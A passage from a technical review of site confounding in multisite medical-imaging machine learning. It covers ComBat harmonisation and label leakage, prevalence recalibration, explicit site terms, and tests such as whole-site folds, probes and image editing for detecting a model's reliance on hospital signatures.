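Before the correction, equally ill patients had the same value at both hospitals. Afterwards their values differ by 0.33, so the correction has created a site effect. A researcher who checked the result by comparing site averages would find nothing wrong, because both are now zero. Making the site averages equal is a form of the marginal invariance described in the previous section, and it has the same flaw.

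Centring does not change how images within each hospital rank on this feature, but in the pooled data it reduces the average difference between diseased and healthy images from 1 to about 0.76. Under complete confounding, every value would become zero and the disease signal would disappear. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015) add in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* that with three or more groups, centring can also create differences between groups that are really the same.

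ComBat's scaling step has a similar problem. If the feature has a standard deviation of 1 in both diseased and healthy patients, combining the two groups raises it to 1.11 at Mount Sinai but only to 1.01 at the NIH. ComBat would treat the extra spread as a scanner effect, and rescaling to remove it would leave the effect of disease about 9% smaller at Mount Sinai than at the NIH.

Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, used real brain scans to measure how much harmonisation can worsen predictions. In one experiment they took four collections of scans from healthy people and kept a different age range from each, so that site and age were almost inseparable. A model's average error in predicting age was 6.2 years without harmonisation and 15.9 years after ComBat, because it then gave everyone roughly the average age.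 When the collections covered the same ages, the error was about 6 years with or without ComBat.

They also used 74 thickness measurements to predict whether people had dementia or mild cognitive impairment. In the confounded version, 100 of the 110 people from one site were patients, compared with 10 of the 110 from the other. The table gives the AUCs, including those for two methods explained below.

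| Harmonisation | Sites with 91% and 9% patients | Both sites with 50% patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| ComBat, ignoring the label | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| ComBat, protecting the label | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| PrettYharmonize | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The balanced column probably gives a better estimate of how well these measurements identify disease, though the two versions contain different people. If so, 0.81 is too high because the classifier partly relied on site differences, and 0.64 is too low because ComBat removed some of the disease signal. A rule based only on site would have an AUC of 0.91 in the confounded version, so site differences could have inflated the classifier's AUC considerably. None of the methods improved on plain pooling when prevalence was equal across sites.

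### Why protecting the label leaks it

The usual defence is to give ComBat the disease label as another covariate. It then estimates the site shift by comparing sites separately among diseased people and among healthy people. In the example with Mount Sinai and the NIH, it would correctly find a shift of zero.

The difficulty comes when developers apply the correction to new images. ComBat's formula subtracts the covariate effects, divides by δₛ and adds the effects back, so it needs to know the label of every image it adjusts. Suppose disease raises a feature by β, and two people at the same site have the same raw measurement but different labels. Rearranging the formula shows that their adjusted values differ by

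β(1 − 1/δₛ).

With β = 1 and δₛ = 1.25, the difference is 0.2, and it comes entirely from the label. A classifier that receives hundreds of such features can combine these differences to infer the label. This formula stops leaking the label only if δₛ is 1, in which case ComBat just shifts the feature. The third row of the table above shows the result of using the test labels in this way. No hospital could reproduce that result, since the label is what the classifier is supposed to predict.

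Many researchers have harmonised a whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets, which lets the test data influence the correction. *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning*, which covers 1,740 healthy people from 36 sites, confirms that this overestimates performance, especially when each site's sample is small.

Protecting the label causes problems even where every label is legitimately available. The shift at each site is an estimate, and any error in it affects every image from that site in the same way. Nygaard and colleagues therefore describe the procedure as replacing the old batch effect with a new one. When one site has most of the patients, the new effect looks like a difference between patients and controls.

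A site with *n*₁ patients and *n*₀ controls contributes information proportional to *n*₁*n*₀/(*n*₁ + *n*₀) to the comparison between the two groups. In the confounded dementia data, this is 9.1 for each site, so the 220 people provide about as much information as 73 people split evenly between patients and controls at each site. An analysis that treats the adjusted data as free of site effects will still use a sample size of 220.

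In one reanalysis, Nygaard and colleagues compared gene activity in cells treated with two versions of a multiple sclerosis drug. After adjustment with ComBat, set to preserve treatment differences, 2,011 genes seemed to differ. Only 11 did when the researchers instead included the batch as a term in the statistical model. In tests on random numbers, false positives persisted even as the sample grew from 12 to 1,200 with the same imbalance. These were tests of individual genes rather than classifiers, but a classifier could learn from the same false differences.

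### Harmonising without the patient's label

Nieto and colleagues propose PrettYharmonize, which adjusts each test image twice, once as if the person were diseased and once as if they were healthy. One model scores both versions, and a second model combines the scores. This avoids data leakage because the calculation doesn't use the true test labels.

It is less clear that PrettYharmonize stops using the site. In simulated data where site was the only clue to the label, it brought balanced accuracy down from 75–83% to 52–59%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But on the dementia data its AUC was 0.84 with confounded sites and 0.71 with balanced ones, much the same pattern as with no harmonisation. On blood tests from intensive care, its AUC was 0.86 when almost all the patients at ten sites had died and almost all those at ten others had survived, and 0.71 when deaths were equally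 common at every site. Nieto and colleagues count the high scores as a success, but a model could score well on their confounded test data by recognising the site. Training on the confounded sites and testing on balanced ones would be more informative.

In the October 2026 preprint *Imputation-Based Harmonization Mitigates Site Effects Without Data Leakage in Machine Learning Studies*, Hillman, Chen and colleagues harmonise the test data with imputed labels, which are plausible values that a statistical model fills in. They report high accuracy on simulated data and brain volumes, without inflated results when the outcome is unbalanced across sites.

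Another option is to estimate the site effect from healthy people only and then apply the correction to everyone. *Effect of data harmonization of multicentric dataset in ASD/TD classification* does this for autism because including patients might shrink the difference between them and controls. In the pneumonia example, the healthy average is zero at both hospitals, so subtracting it would leave equally ill patients with equal values. This approach can also help at a new site. In *Enhancing Multi-Center Generalization of Machine Learning-Based Depression Diagnosis From Resting-State fMRI*, the largest improvement on an independent dataset came from using some of its healthy volunteers to estimate and remove the site's bias.

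Research studies recruit healthy volunteers, but hospital archives contain few. A Mount Sinai patient without pneumonia may well have another condition, since effusions are about four times as common in its images as in the NIH's. Centring on patients without pneumonia would therefore mistake some effects of illness for effects of the scanner. It is cleaner to scan the same people at every site, so that any difference must come from the equipment or procedure. Nieto and colleagues point out that this costs money and that equipment changes over time.

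Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Beyond Site Bias for OOD Generalization in Brain Networks*, use the patients too, but avoid the leak by leaving out ComBat's scaling. For each connection between two brain regions, they fit a regression at each training site with terms for the covariates and the diagnosis. They then subtract the site's constant and the covariate effects but not the diagnosis effect. The diagnosis term keeps disease from distorting the other estimates, and the correction doesn't require a new patient's diagnosis.

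Wang and colleagues fit a separate regression at each site because a covariate may have different effects in different places. Suppose patients at one site are ten years older than controls, and a connection weakens by 0.03 a year there but by 0.02 a year in the pooled data. Subtracting the pooled age effect would leave a false difference of 0.1 between patients and controls. A new site has no such regression, so the method uses a weighted average of the corrections from the training sites. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains. They report accuracy up to 10.3% higher, in relative terms, than competing methods at sites left out of training, but their system has two other new components, so this figure does not measure the effect of the correction alone.

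Harmonisation is safest when there is little confounding to correct. *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025) recommends that the populations at different sites be as alike as possible in age, sex and health, and warns against using ComBat "as a black box". Yang and colleagues conclude in their survey that current methods can make sites indistinguishable, but that researchers still need to verify that biological information survives. Even careful harmonisation can leave estimates of a model's accuracy biased. In *Biased accuracy in multisite machine-learning studies due to incomplete removal*, Solanes, Palau and colleagues (2021) removed site effects from both training and test sets, but their accuracy estimates were still inflated, or occasionally reduced, unless they also allowed for site when calculating them.

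### Recalibrating scores to a common prevalence

Developers can instead leave the features alone and remove the site offset from the score. Let *r* be the probability that the network gives an image from site *s*, where the training prevalence was πₛ. Kina and Petersen convert it to the probability at a reference prevalence π*, the same for every site:

r* = (π*/πₛ)r / [(π*/πₛ)r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − πₛ))(1 − r)].

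In log-odds, this is only a shift:

logit(r*) = logit(r) − logit(πₛ) + logit(π*).

The formula subtracts the site's offset and adds the same constant for every image. An image with no evidence either way should score 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH, which is the prevalence at each site. With a reference prevalence of 5%, both scores become 5%.

| Evidence in the image | Score at Mount Sinai | Score at the NIH | Recalibrated score at both |
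|---|---|---|---|
| Five times as common without pneumonia | 9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| None either way | 34.2% | 1.2% | 5% |
| Five times as common with pneumonia | 72% | 6% | 21% |

Choosing 10% instead of 5% would raise all the recalibrated scores but leave their order unchanged.

A real network's offset may be larger or smaller than the ideal one, so Kina and Petersen fit the correction to data. For each group, they weight the validation images so that diseased and healthy images count equally, then fit a smooth curve that maps raw scores to probabilities. They then use the curve for a new image's group to convert its score.

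They tested this on collapsed lungs, with chest drains as the misleading clue. In the training data, 75% of the images with a collapsed lung showed a drain, and 75% of the images without a collapsed lung showed no drain. The table gives the AUC before and after recalibration, for test images that fit this pattern and for those that contradict it. The DenseNet is a convolutional network trained in full, while MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight are foundation models whose encoders stayed frozen. SIIM-ACR is a second public collection.

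| Network and data | Fits the pattern, before | After | Contradicts it, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CheXpert | 0.995 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet, SIIM-ACR | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, CheXpert | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight, CheXpert | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.89 |

For the DenseNet on CheXpert, the AUC rose from 0.23 to 0.73 on images that contradict the pattern and fell from 0.995 to 0.73 on images that fit it. Much of the 0.995 came from recognising drains, so the fall doesn't mean that the network became worse at recognising collapsed lungs. The rough model used earlier for pneumonia supports this. With a true AUC of 0.73 and the ideal offset for this training data, it predicts an AUC of 0.99 on images that fit the pattern and 0.12 on images that contradict it. An offset somewhat smaller than the ideal would therefore account for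 most of the original gap.

Recalibration worked less neatly in the other rows. On SIIM-ACR, the network still did better on images that fit the pattern, so some of the offset remained. The two foundation models instead did better on images that contradict the pattern. Recalibration may have overcorrected them, or the images may differ in difficulty, since a collapsed lung is harder to recognise once a drain has partly re-expanded it. Recalibration also slightly worsened networks that Kina and Petersen had already trained with a penalty on score differences between groups.

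### What recalibration leaves unchanged

Because the fitted curves rise, recalibration cannot change the ranking of scores within a group. Kina and Petersen conclude that the DenseNet's features still contained signs of disease and that its final layers were the main problem. That seems right for this network, but if a network has learned little about disease within each site, recalibration will not add that information. For the network that Zech and colleagues trained on both hospitals, recalibration would leave the AUC within each hospital unchanged. In the rough model, the pooled AUC would fall from 0.93 to about 0.79.

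The evidence comes from a single clue, whether or not a drain is present. The test sets had 100 images, or about 25 for each combination of drain and disease, so an AUC of 0.73 has a standard error of roughly 0.07. Repeating the training ten times does not reduce this uncertainty, because the test images stayed the same. Most of the CheXpert drain labels came from another network, which had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 images, and the researchers kept only the images with its most confident predictions.

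The correction also requires the group of every new image. This is easier to obtain when images are grouped by hospital than when they are grouped by drain, since a hospital knows where it took its own radiographs. But a hospital outside the training data has no curve, and fitting one requires labelled images of both classes from that hospital.

Recalibration cancels the effect of the site signature, but the network still uses it. Suppose Mount Sinai buys a machine whose images look like the NIH's. The software would still apply the Mount Sinai correction because the recorded site is the same, so patients scanned on the new machine could have corrected odds up to 43 times too low. The corrected score is stable only while each recorded site keeps the signature it had when developers fitted its recalibration curve.

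### Whether a site's base rate is legitimate information

All these corrections rest on the disputable assumption that a site's prevalence should not affect a patient's score. A doctor on a ward where a third of the patients have pneumonia has good reason to suspect it more readily than a doctor in an outpatient clinic. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* (Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda, 2017) defines confounding in a way that allows for this. A variable that affects the images confounds a model only if its association with the target differs between the training sample and the population where the model will be used. By this definition, site is not a confounder for a classifier used only at its training hospitals, as long as their prevalences do not change.

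Discarding the base rate in that case can lead to the wrong treatment. Suppose doctors give antibiotics when the probability of pneumonia exceeds 10%. If an image favors pneumonia by five to one, the probability is 72% at Mount Sinai and 6% at the NIH, so they should treat a patient with that image at Mount Sinai but not at the NIH. If they took the recalibrated score of 21% as a probability, they would treat both.

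The argument against including a hospital's prevalence in the score is that prevalence depends partly on how images are labelled. Mount Sinai's 34.2% reflects a broad labelling rule as well as sick patients, and the rule doesn't help identify who needs antibiotics. Prevalence also changes with the season, or when a hospital opens a new clinic. A network that has learned last year's rate will keep applying it, even to similar-looking images from other hospitals. Doctors who don't know that the score already includes the base rate may also adjust for it themselves, counting it twice.

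Kina and Petersen cite proofs that, apart from degenerate cases, no score can be calibrated at two sites with different disease prevalences and also have the same average for diseased patients at both sites and the same average for healthy patients at both sites. A better network would not remove this conflict, so developers have to decide whether the score should report the patient's probability of disease at that hospital or the strength of the evidence in the image.

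One proposal is to give the model the site as an ordinary input and let training set its weight. Rao and colleagues argue that including the site helps the model if the association between site and disease is real. If it is not, the input should do no harm as long as the relationship between the target and all the inputs together is the same in training and use, and the model can represent that relationship.

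This condition fails when prevalence changes, because the site offset is part of the relationship that must stay fixed. In two experiments, one with sex as the confounder and one with site, Rao and colleagues found that models with the confounder as an input were less accurate than models that ignored it. Adjusting the images or weighting the training examples did not improve accuracy over ignoring the confounder. But the confounder was unrelated to the target in their test data, so the experiments show what happens when an association in the training data is absent at test time. They do not show whether using site as an input helps at a hospital where prevalence is stable.

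### An explicit, adjustable site term

A compromise is to keep the base rate but take it out of the network. The model reports the evidence in the image, and the hospital adds its own prevalence πₕ:

log-odds of disease = evidence from the image + logit(πₕ).

When the evidence for disease is five to one, a patient at a hospital with a prevalence of 10% has a 36% probability of disease. If prevalence doubles in winter, the hospital changes only the prevalence figure, and the probability becomes 56%. Doctors can see both the evidence and the prevalence, so they know what the score already includes. The ranking of patients within the hospital stays the same, and a researcher comparing patients across hospitals can use the evidence alone.

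This works only if the evidence contains no hidden site offset. Developers could obtain such evidence by recalibration, or by including the known term logit(πₛ) in the score during training. With that term fixed, learning the ideal offset would not lower the training loss, because the term already supplies it. Fitting the term's size during training would be riskier. If the image reveals the site, the offset can come from the term, the network or both with the same training loss, so removing the term later could leave part of the offset behind. Nygaard and colleagues advise keeping batch as a term in the analysis, instead of adjusting the data first, for similar reasons.

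The hospital also has to know its prevalence. Checking 400 randomly chosen images would estimate a prevalence of 10% to within about three percentage points. An error in the estimate shifts every patient's log-odds equally, and even one that doubles the odds is minor compared with a hidden factor of 43. A large hospital might want separate terms for its inpatient wards and emergency department, because Mount Sinai's portable scans differed between the two. Whoever checks the images should use the definition of pneumonia that doctors will act on. If the prevalence comes from software that counts every hedged report as positive, that labelling rule will affect the score again through the new term.

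## Tests of whether a model still relies on site

After applying a remedy, developers need to know whether the model's disease score still depends on the site signature. Researchers have several tests for this, but a model that relies on the site can pass most of them.

### A classifier given only the site name

In the simplest test, developers train a classifier on the site name alone and compare its accuracy with the image model's. Sen, Borle and colleagues (2018) did this for brain MRI classifiers in *A general prediction model for the detection of ADHD and Autism*. They used a public collection of scans from seven sites, of people with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and another from 17 sites, of people with and without autism.

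| Classifier | ADHD accuracy | Autism accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the larger class | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Site name only | 66.0% | 55.0% |
| MRI | 67.4% | 64.3% |
| MRI, on site-balanced test data | 69.9% | 63.5% |

Sen and colleagues describe the MRI models as much more accurate than the site-only ones, which is fair for autism. For ADHD, the difference is only 1.4 percentage points, or two or three of the 171 people in the held-out test set. Site is a weak predictor of autism because most sites had similar shares of patients. Judging by the counts, always guessing the more common class at each site would be right about 56% of the time.

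A site-only classifier shows how well site alone predicts diagnosis, but not whether the image model relies on site. Two models can each classify about two thirds of people correctly but be right about different people. Sen and colleagues therefore also removed people from the test sets until about half of those from each site were patients, so that a site-only rule would score 50%. The MRI models, which they did not retrain, did about as well as before. At the Oregon site, which had 6 patients and 28 controls, accuracy was 68%. A model that called everyone there healthy would have scored 82% on the original test data and 50% on the balanced data.

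This is fairly good evidence that the ADHD model relied little on site, even though the site name predicted ADHD almost as well as the scans did. But the balanced test set was small. The accuracy of 69.88% matches 58 correct answers out of 83, which would give a standard error of about five percentage points, so the check could have missed a moderate drop in accuracy.

Published figures can sometimes put a limit on the site-only accuracy. Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning classification of reading disability with regional brain volume features*, used scans from eight sites to classify 96 children with a reading disability and 96 without, and reached 77% accuracy. They matched the two groups by age and sex, which left patients more common at some sites than at others, with a chi-squared statistic of 18.11. They stratified the split between training and test data by site,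 so a network that recognised the site could have benefited. But when the two classes are the same size, a site-only rule can be right at most

½(1 + √(χ²/*n*))

of the time, where *n* is the number of people. Here the limit is 65%, so site alone is unlikely to explain the 77%, although it could explain part of it.

If a network uses differences between wards or scanners within a hospital, a classifier given only the hospital's name will also understate how much accuracy those differences could add.

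### Within-site AUC and changes in prevalence

Within-site AUC cannot detect a pure site offset because the offset does not change the order of the scores within each hospital. Test data with different prevalences can reveal the offset.

Suppose that at each of two sites, the evidence in the images supports a score of 6 for half the diseased images and 3 for the other half, and a score of 4 for half the healthy images and 1 for the other half. One network gives exactly these scores, and another adds 4 to the score of every image from site A.

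| Image | Scores without an offset | Scores with an offset at A |
|---|---|---|
| A, diseased | 6 or 3 | 10 or 7 |
| A, healthy | 4 or 1 | 8 or 5 |
| B, diseased | 6 or 3 | 6 or 3 |
| B, healthy | 4 or 1 | 4 or 1 |

Within each site, both networks rank three of the four possible pairs correctly, so their within-site AUC is 0.75. The next table gives their AUCs on pooled test sets with 20 images from each site.

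| Prevalence at A / B in the test data | AUC without an offset | AUC with an offset at A |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20%, as in training | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 20% / 80% | 0.75 | 0.44 |

The balanced test set alone would not show that the second network relies on site, because a slightly worse network could also have an AUC of 0.69. On balanced data, the offset helps when the diseased image comes from A and the healthy one from B, and hurts in the reverse case, so the two effects partly cancel. The drop from 0.89 to 0.44 is much clearer evidence. Developers can get the same information without building new test sets by calculating the AUC separately for the two kinds of cross-site pair. Here it is 1.00 when the diseased image comes from A and 0.25 when it comes from B.

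A change in AUC between test sets does not prove that a network uses the site, because the patients may also differ. Suppose there is no offset, but A's patients are sicker, so all diseased images score 6 at A and 3 at B. Healthy images score 4 or 1 at both sites. The AUC is then 0.90 with the training prevalences and 0.60 with the reversed ones, even though the network does not use the site.

Developers can tell these cases apart by comparing the diseased images from A with the healthy images from each site. If A's patients are merely sicker, the AUC is 1.00 in both comparisons. With the offset, it is 0.75 against healthy images from A and 1.00 against those from B. This test works only if the images labelled healthy are alike at both sites, which is doubtful for hospitals such as Mount Sinai, where patients without pneumonia often have other conditions.

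These tests also need enough images in every combination of site and label, so they are impossible under complete confounding and imprecise when one site has few patients with the disease.

Pooled collections sometimes include patients who don't fit their hospital's usual pattern, which allows a small test of whether a model relies on site. Among the hospitals that contributed breast cancer slides to The Cancer Genome Atlas, the University of Chicago was the only one where most patients had African ancestry. Howard and colleagues reasoned that a network might learn to associate Chicago's staining with African ancestry and then misclassify the hospital's European patients. When networks trained on other Chicago slides predicted African ancestry for part of a Chicago slide, they were wrong significantly more often than networks trained on none. The test used 2,206 image tiles, but these came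 from only 20 patients, three of them with European ancestry, so the result depends on very few people.

### Folds that keep each site whole

In cross-validation, researchers divide the data into parts called folds and test the network on each fold after training it on the others. If they assign patients to folds at random, most sites appear in both the training and the test data. Keeping all of a site's patients in one fold instead excludes the test sites from the training data. If the network performs worse with whole-site folds than with random ones, it may have been relying on site.

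Whole sites are hard to divide evenly among folds, because one site may supply most of the patients with a particular mutation. Howard and colleagues used quadratic programming, an optimisation method, to assign hospitals to three folds with outcome rates as similar as possible. They then trained networks with both kinds of fold to predict 58 features of tumours and patients, such as mutations, tumour stage and ancestry.

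The AUC fell by an average of 0.069 when all of a hospital's images were kept in one fold instead of being assigned to folds at random. The changes ranged from a rise of 0.042 to a fall of 0.291. With random folds, the networks could predict 56 of the 58 features better than chance. When each hospital was kept in one fold, the AUC fell for 51 of these, and the networks could no longer predict 20 of them.

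Some AUCs fell below 0.5, including the one for a rearrangement of the *ALK* gene in squamous cell lung cancer, which fell from 0.678 to 0.404. A network that has learned to associate certain staining with a mutation could do worse than chance at new hospitals if similar staining there goes with the absence of the mutation. But Howard and colleagues note that some of the alterations were rare, so chance could also explain large changes.

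The test seems to give some indication of which findings will hold up elsewhere. Earlier studies, including one by the same group, had confirmed on external data that networks can detect *BRAF* mutations and microsatellite instability, a defect in DNA repair, in colon cancer. Both remained detectable with whole-site folds and most forms of colour normalisation. Microsatellite instability remained detectable even though one fold held more than three quarters of the patients.

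Goya-Maldonado, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues (2025) ran the same comparison in *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth*, using brain scans of 2,772 people with depression and 4,240 without, from 31 sites. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) and a DenseNet on detailed maps of cortical thickness and folding. They divided the data into ten folds in two ways, first with every site represented in each fold and then with each site kept within a single fold. The table gives balanced accuracies.

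| Data and folds | DenseNet | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Sites mixed across folds | 57.8% | 55.1% |
| Sites kept whole | 51.2% | 52.8% |
| Sites mixed, after ComBat | 56.1% | 47.8% |
| Sites kept whole, after ComBat | 50.8% | 52.0% |

Site could easily explain the results on mixed folds. Four of the sites had only patients, and several large ones had far more controls than patients. Based on the published counts, classifying everyone as depressed at sites where patients were more common than in the whole sample, and everyone else as a control, would give a balanced accuracy of about 64%, which is higher than either model achieved from the brain maps.

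ComBat removed the SVM's advantage on mixed folds, but the DenseNet still scored about five points higher on mixed folds than on whole-site ones. This is probably because ComBat adjusts the shift and scale of each measurement separately, so combinations of measurements can still carry traces of the site that a DenseNet can detect and a linear model may not. In earlier work with coarser measurements, the researchers found that ComBat cut an SVM's balanced accuracy on mixed folds from as much as 62% to 52%. They concluded that ComBat had removed the site effect, but results from a linear model alone could not show whether that was true for other models.

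### Other reasons for a drop on new sites

Even a network that ignores the association between site and disease may do worse at new sites. Unfamiliar staining or scanners can make the disease harder to recognise. Patients there may have different forms of the disease, and their doctors may label it differently. Howard and colleagues warn that cross-validation folds that keep each site whole can also hide a real biological association if it occurs at only one hospital.

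Colour normalisation and random colour changes reduced the problem in the experiments. When each site was kept within a single fold, 36% of the predictable features became undetectable without these methods, compared with 18–27% with them. The methods could help either by weakening a shortcut or by making new slides look more like the training slides, so the improvement does not show which problem the networks had.

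The depression results are ambiguous for the same reason. The models may have learned only to recognise sites, or they may have learned real signs of depression that depend on the scanner and do not carry over to another one. Within-site AUCs from the mixed folds could help to distinguish these explanations, because models using only a site offset would rank patients no better than chance within each site. Near-chance results on new sites are not inevitable in psychiatric imaging. Sen and colleagues cite a study by Abraham and colleagues that reached 66.8% accuracy for autism while holding out each of 16 sites in turn.

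Repeating the comparison with equal prevalence at every site would also help. Site then no longer predicts the label, so any remaining drop must come mostly from unfamiliar images or patients. In Zech and colleagues' balanced cohort, the AUC was almost the same on the internal test as at Indiana. This suggests that unfamiliar images accounted for little of the much larger gaps in their unbalanced cohorts.

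Good performance on new sites doesn't prove that a network doesn't use the site signature. If the network adds the same offset to the score of every image from a new hospital, the AUC there stays the same. The new hospital may also share a misleading clue with the training hospitals. For example, if all of them use a particular portable scanner for their sickest patients, a network that detects the scanner will do well at each of them and fail only at a hospital that uses it differently.

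### Reading the site from the representation

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict the site from a finished network's internal representation. If the probe succeeds, the representation encodes the site, but the network may not rely on that information to make its predictions. This limit applies to the hospital probes of Compton and colleagues.

Sen and colleagues could predict a person's site with 92% accuracy from the features of the functional scans, yet their MRI models predicted ADHD and autism about as well on the site-balanced test data as on the original data. They also found that the first few principal components, the directions in which the scans varied most, contained most of the differences between sites. A model trained without these components could no longer predict the disorders. This could mean that the original model relied on site, or that the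 same components also contained information about ADHD and autism. The site-balanced results make the second explanation more likely.

A probe can also miss site information that is present. Like the site head in adversarial training, it may be too simple, or it may have too few training images to detect a weak but useful trace. Researchers may also probe the wrong layer. If they use a weak classifier on an early layer, later layers may be able to extract what it missed. The most relevant representation to probe is the one that feeds the disease head, but even there a negative result applies only to the kind of probe they used.

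Using many detectors together reduces some of these problems. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) present software with more than 20 methods for finding shortcuts. They tested 12 of these methods on artificial representations in which some of the numbers differed by a known amount between two groups, and counted how many methods reported a shortcut.

Of the 12 methods, three always raised an alarm, even when the groups did not differ, and four never did, even when the groups differed by two standard deviations. Those four need training history or disease predictions, which the artificial data did not contain. Only the remaining five responded to the size of the difference. Requiring at least seven alarms eliminated the false positives in this experiment.

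Cajas and colleagues tested for sex, age and race rather than hospital. On CheXpert representations, six to eight of 13 methods detected the patient's sex, depending on the network. Without the three methods that always raise an alarm, three to five of the remaining ten did. In their software, a shortcut is information about such an attribute that remains in the representation once the disease label is known. This definition concerns what the representation encodes, so agreement between several methods would still not establish that the model relies on the attribute.

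### Varying how strongly a network encodes site

A probe measures how strongly a single network encodes an attribute. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained many networks that encoded an attribute to different degrees, then checked whether the networks' errors varied with the strength of the encoding. Most of the experiments concerned age, but the method could also work for site.

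Each network had a disease head and an age head attached to the same encoder. The researchers multiplied the age head's training signal by a chosen factor before it reached the encoder. A positive factor made the encoder represent age more strongly, zero gave an ordinary disease network, and a negative factor trained the encoder not to represent age, as in adversarial training. They trained 125 networks per dataset, using 25 factors with five random starts each.

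In one study, researchers froze each encoder after training and trained a linear probe on its features to predict age. They also measured how much each network's sensitivity and false-positive rate changed with the patient's age. If the networks that encode age more strongly also perform less evenly across ages, the networks are probably relying on age.

The table shows the results for pleural effusion in the NIH radiographs. Brown and colleagues made the second and third datasets by removing selected images from the first. A positive correlation means that stronger encoding went with more uneven performance.

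| Training data | Average age gap, patients with and without effusion | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.67 |
| Balanced | Close to zero | −0.12 (not significant) |

The experiment also shows that how strongly a network encodes an attribute is a poor guide to how much it relies on that attribute. Among networks that encoded age about equally well (their probes predicted it with an average error of 8.5–9.5 years), performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data, and by about 47% after training on the biased data.

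Brown and colleagues found another example in a network that recognises skin conditions. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the network encoded age strongly and detected acne less reliably in older patients. But the correlation between age encoding and uneven performance was 0.18 (*p* = 0.07), so they concluded that reliance on age was probably not the main cause. Acne may look different in older patients, for example, or the training data may contain too few of them.

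That conclusion is less certain than it sounds, because 0.18 is hardly different from the correlation of 0.22 that they counted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion in the original data. With about a hundred networks in each experiment, 0.22 happened to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance and 0.18 did not. The difference between the results on the biased and balanced datasets is much stronger evidence that the method works.

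To test for reliance on site, developers could replace the age head with a site head and measure how much each network's AUC changes when they reverse the sites' disease prevalences. They would need to give the site head the disease label, because otherwise a negative factor would push the networks towards marginal invariance, which is the wrong goal when prevalences differ.

Brown and colleagues add that the factor must produce a wide range of encoding, and that each group of patients must be large enough to measure performance reliably. The method shows whether a way of training tends to produce reliance on the site, but not how much a particular finished network relies on it. Developers who have only a finished network cannot use the method.

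### Changing the site signature in an image

The most direct test is to change the site signature in an image, leave the anatomy alone and see whether the disease score changes. If a network has fully learned the offsets, replacing a Mount Sinai signature with an NIH one should lower its predicted log-odds of pneumonia by about 3.75, however ill the patient is. DeGrave and colleagues ran a limited version of this test by swapping the left–right markers between radiographs.

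Editing one clue can reveal reliance only on that clue. If a network can identify the hospital equally well from image texture, swapping the markers may change its output very little. A more complete edit would also have to alter the texture, contrast and framing. A laboratory can scan the same tumour slide on two scanners, which keeps the tissue identical but does not change the staining. Doing this with radiographs would mean exposing a patient to radiation again.

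Image generators can make broader changes, but they introduce errors of their own. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that adds a chosen disease to a real chest radiograph while trying to keep everything else the same. A site test would instead need to change the features that reveal the site and keep the disease the same, but the same difficulties would arise.

Two radiology readers each examined 400 edited images and judged 93% of them realistic, but this figure is hard to interpret because they saw no unedited images for comparison. The program added the requested disease in 89–99% of images for six of the eight conditions tested. The rate was only 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules, so the researchers dropped both.

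The program also made unrequested changes. When the request was for fluid in the lungs, an enlarged heart also appeared in 92% of the images. This is medically plausible because heart failure often causes both, but an enlarged heart also appeared in 35–50% of the images when any of the other conditions was requested.

Cooke and colleagues used the program to test four existing classifiers. They added one disease to radiographs that had been reported as normal and recorded how the scores for the other diseases changed. All four classifiers gave higher scores for diseases that the researchers had not asked the program to add. Adding a lung mass raised the other scores from Ark+, a foundation model, by 20 to 58 percentile points. Cooke and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the classifiers use one disease as a clue to another. That may be right, but if the program often enlarges the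 heart when it adds a mass, a higher score for an enlarged heart is partly correct.

Editing may also introduce changes that no reader can see, as Cooke and colleagues acknowledge. The program's image generator was trained on MIMIC-CXR, so it could leave traces of that hospital's signature on any image it edits. A change in score could then come from the new disease, the new signature or both.

Developers who edit site signatures can guard against some of these problems. A separate site classifier should assign the edited images to the new hospital; if it doesn't, an unchanged disease score is weak evidence that the model ignores site. Radiologists who cannot tell which images are edited should find the same diseases before and after editing. Developers can also "convert" images from a hospital to that same hospital, where any change in the score measures the effect of the editing program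 itself. They should report the change for each image as well as the average, because increases for some patients can cancel decreases for others.

Testing a model on edited images can be less informative if it was also trained on edited images. When Cooke and colleagues trained a new classifier on both real and edited radiographs, adding one disease to a radiograph had much less effect on the classifier's scores for other diseases. But the same program edited the training and test images, so part of this improvement may come from the classifier learning to ignore traces the program leaves. The results on real images are better evidence, with AUC rising by 3–19% on internal tests and by 1–11% on external tests for five of six diseases.

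### How a model can pass after each remedy

Within-site AUC will miss an offset that is the same for every image from a hospital, whichever remedy developers use. Whole-site folds will also miss it if developers calculate the AUC separately for each held-out hospital. The other tests depend more on the remedy.

Reversing the prevalences can give a misleading result after training with a penalty that ignores the label, because the penalty may cause the network to raise its scores at the low-prevalence site. If the offset of 4 in the invented example applied to site B instead of A, the AUC would rise from 0.44 with the training prevalences to 0.89 with the reversed ones, and developers who looked only for a fall would miss the reliance on site. ComBat can create the same reversed offset when it ignores the label.

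If one hospital's patients are sicker, a penalty given the label may lead the network to use the site to make diseased patients' scores equally high at both hospitals. Its AUC will then stay the same when the prevalences change, because it uses the site.

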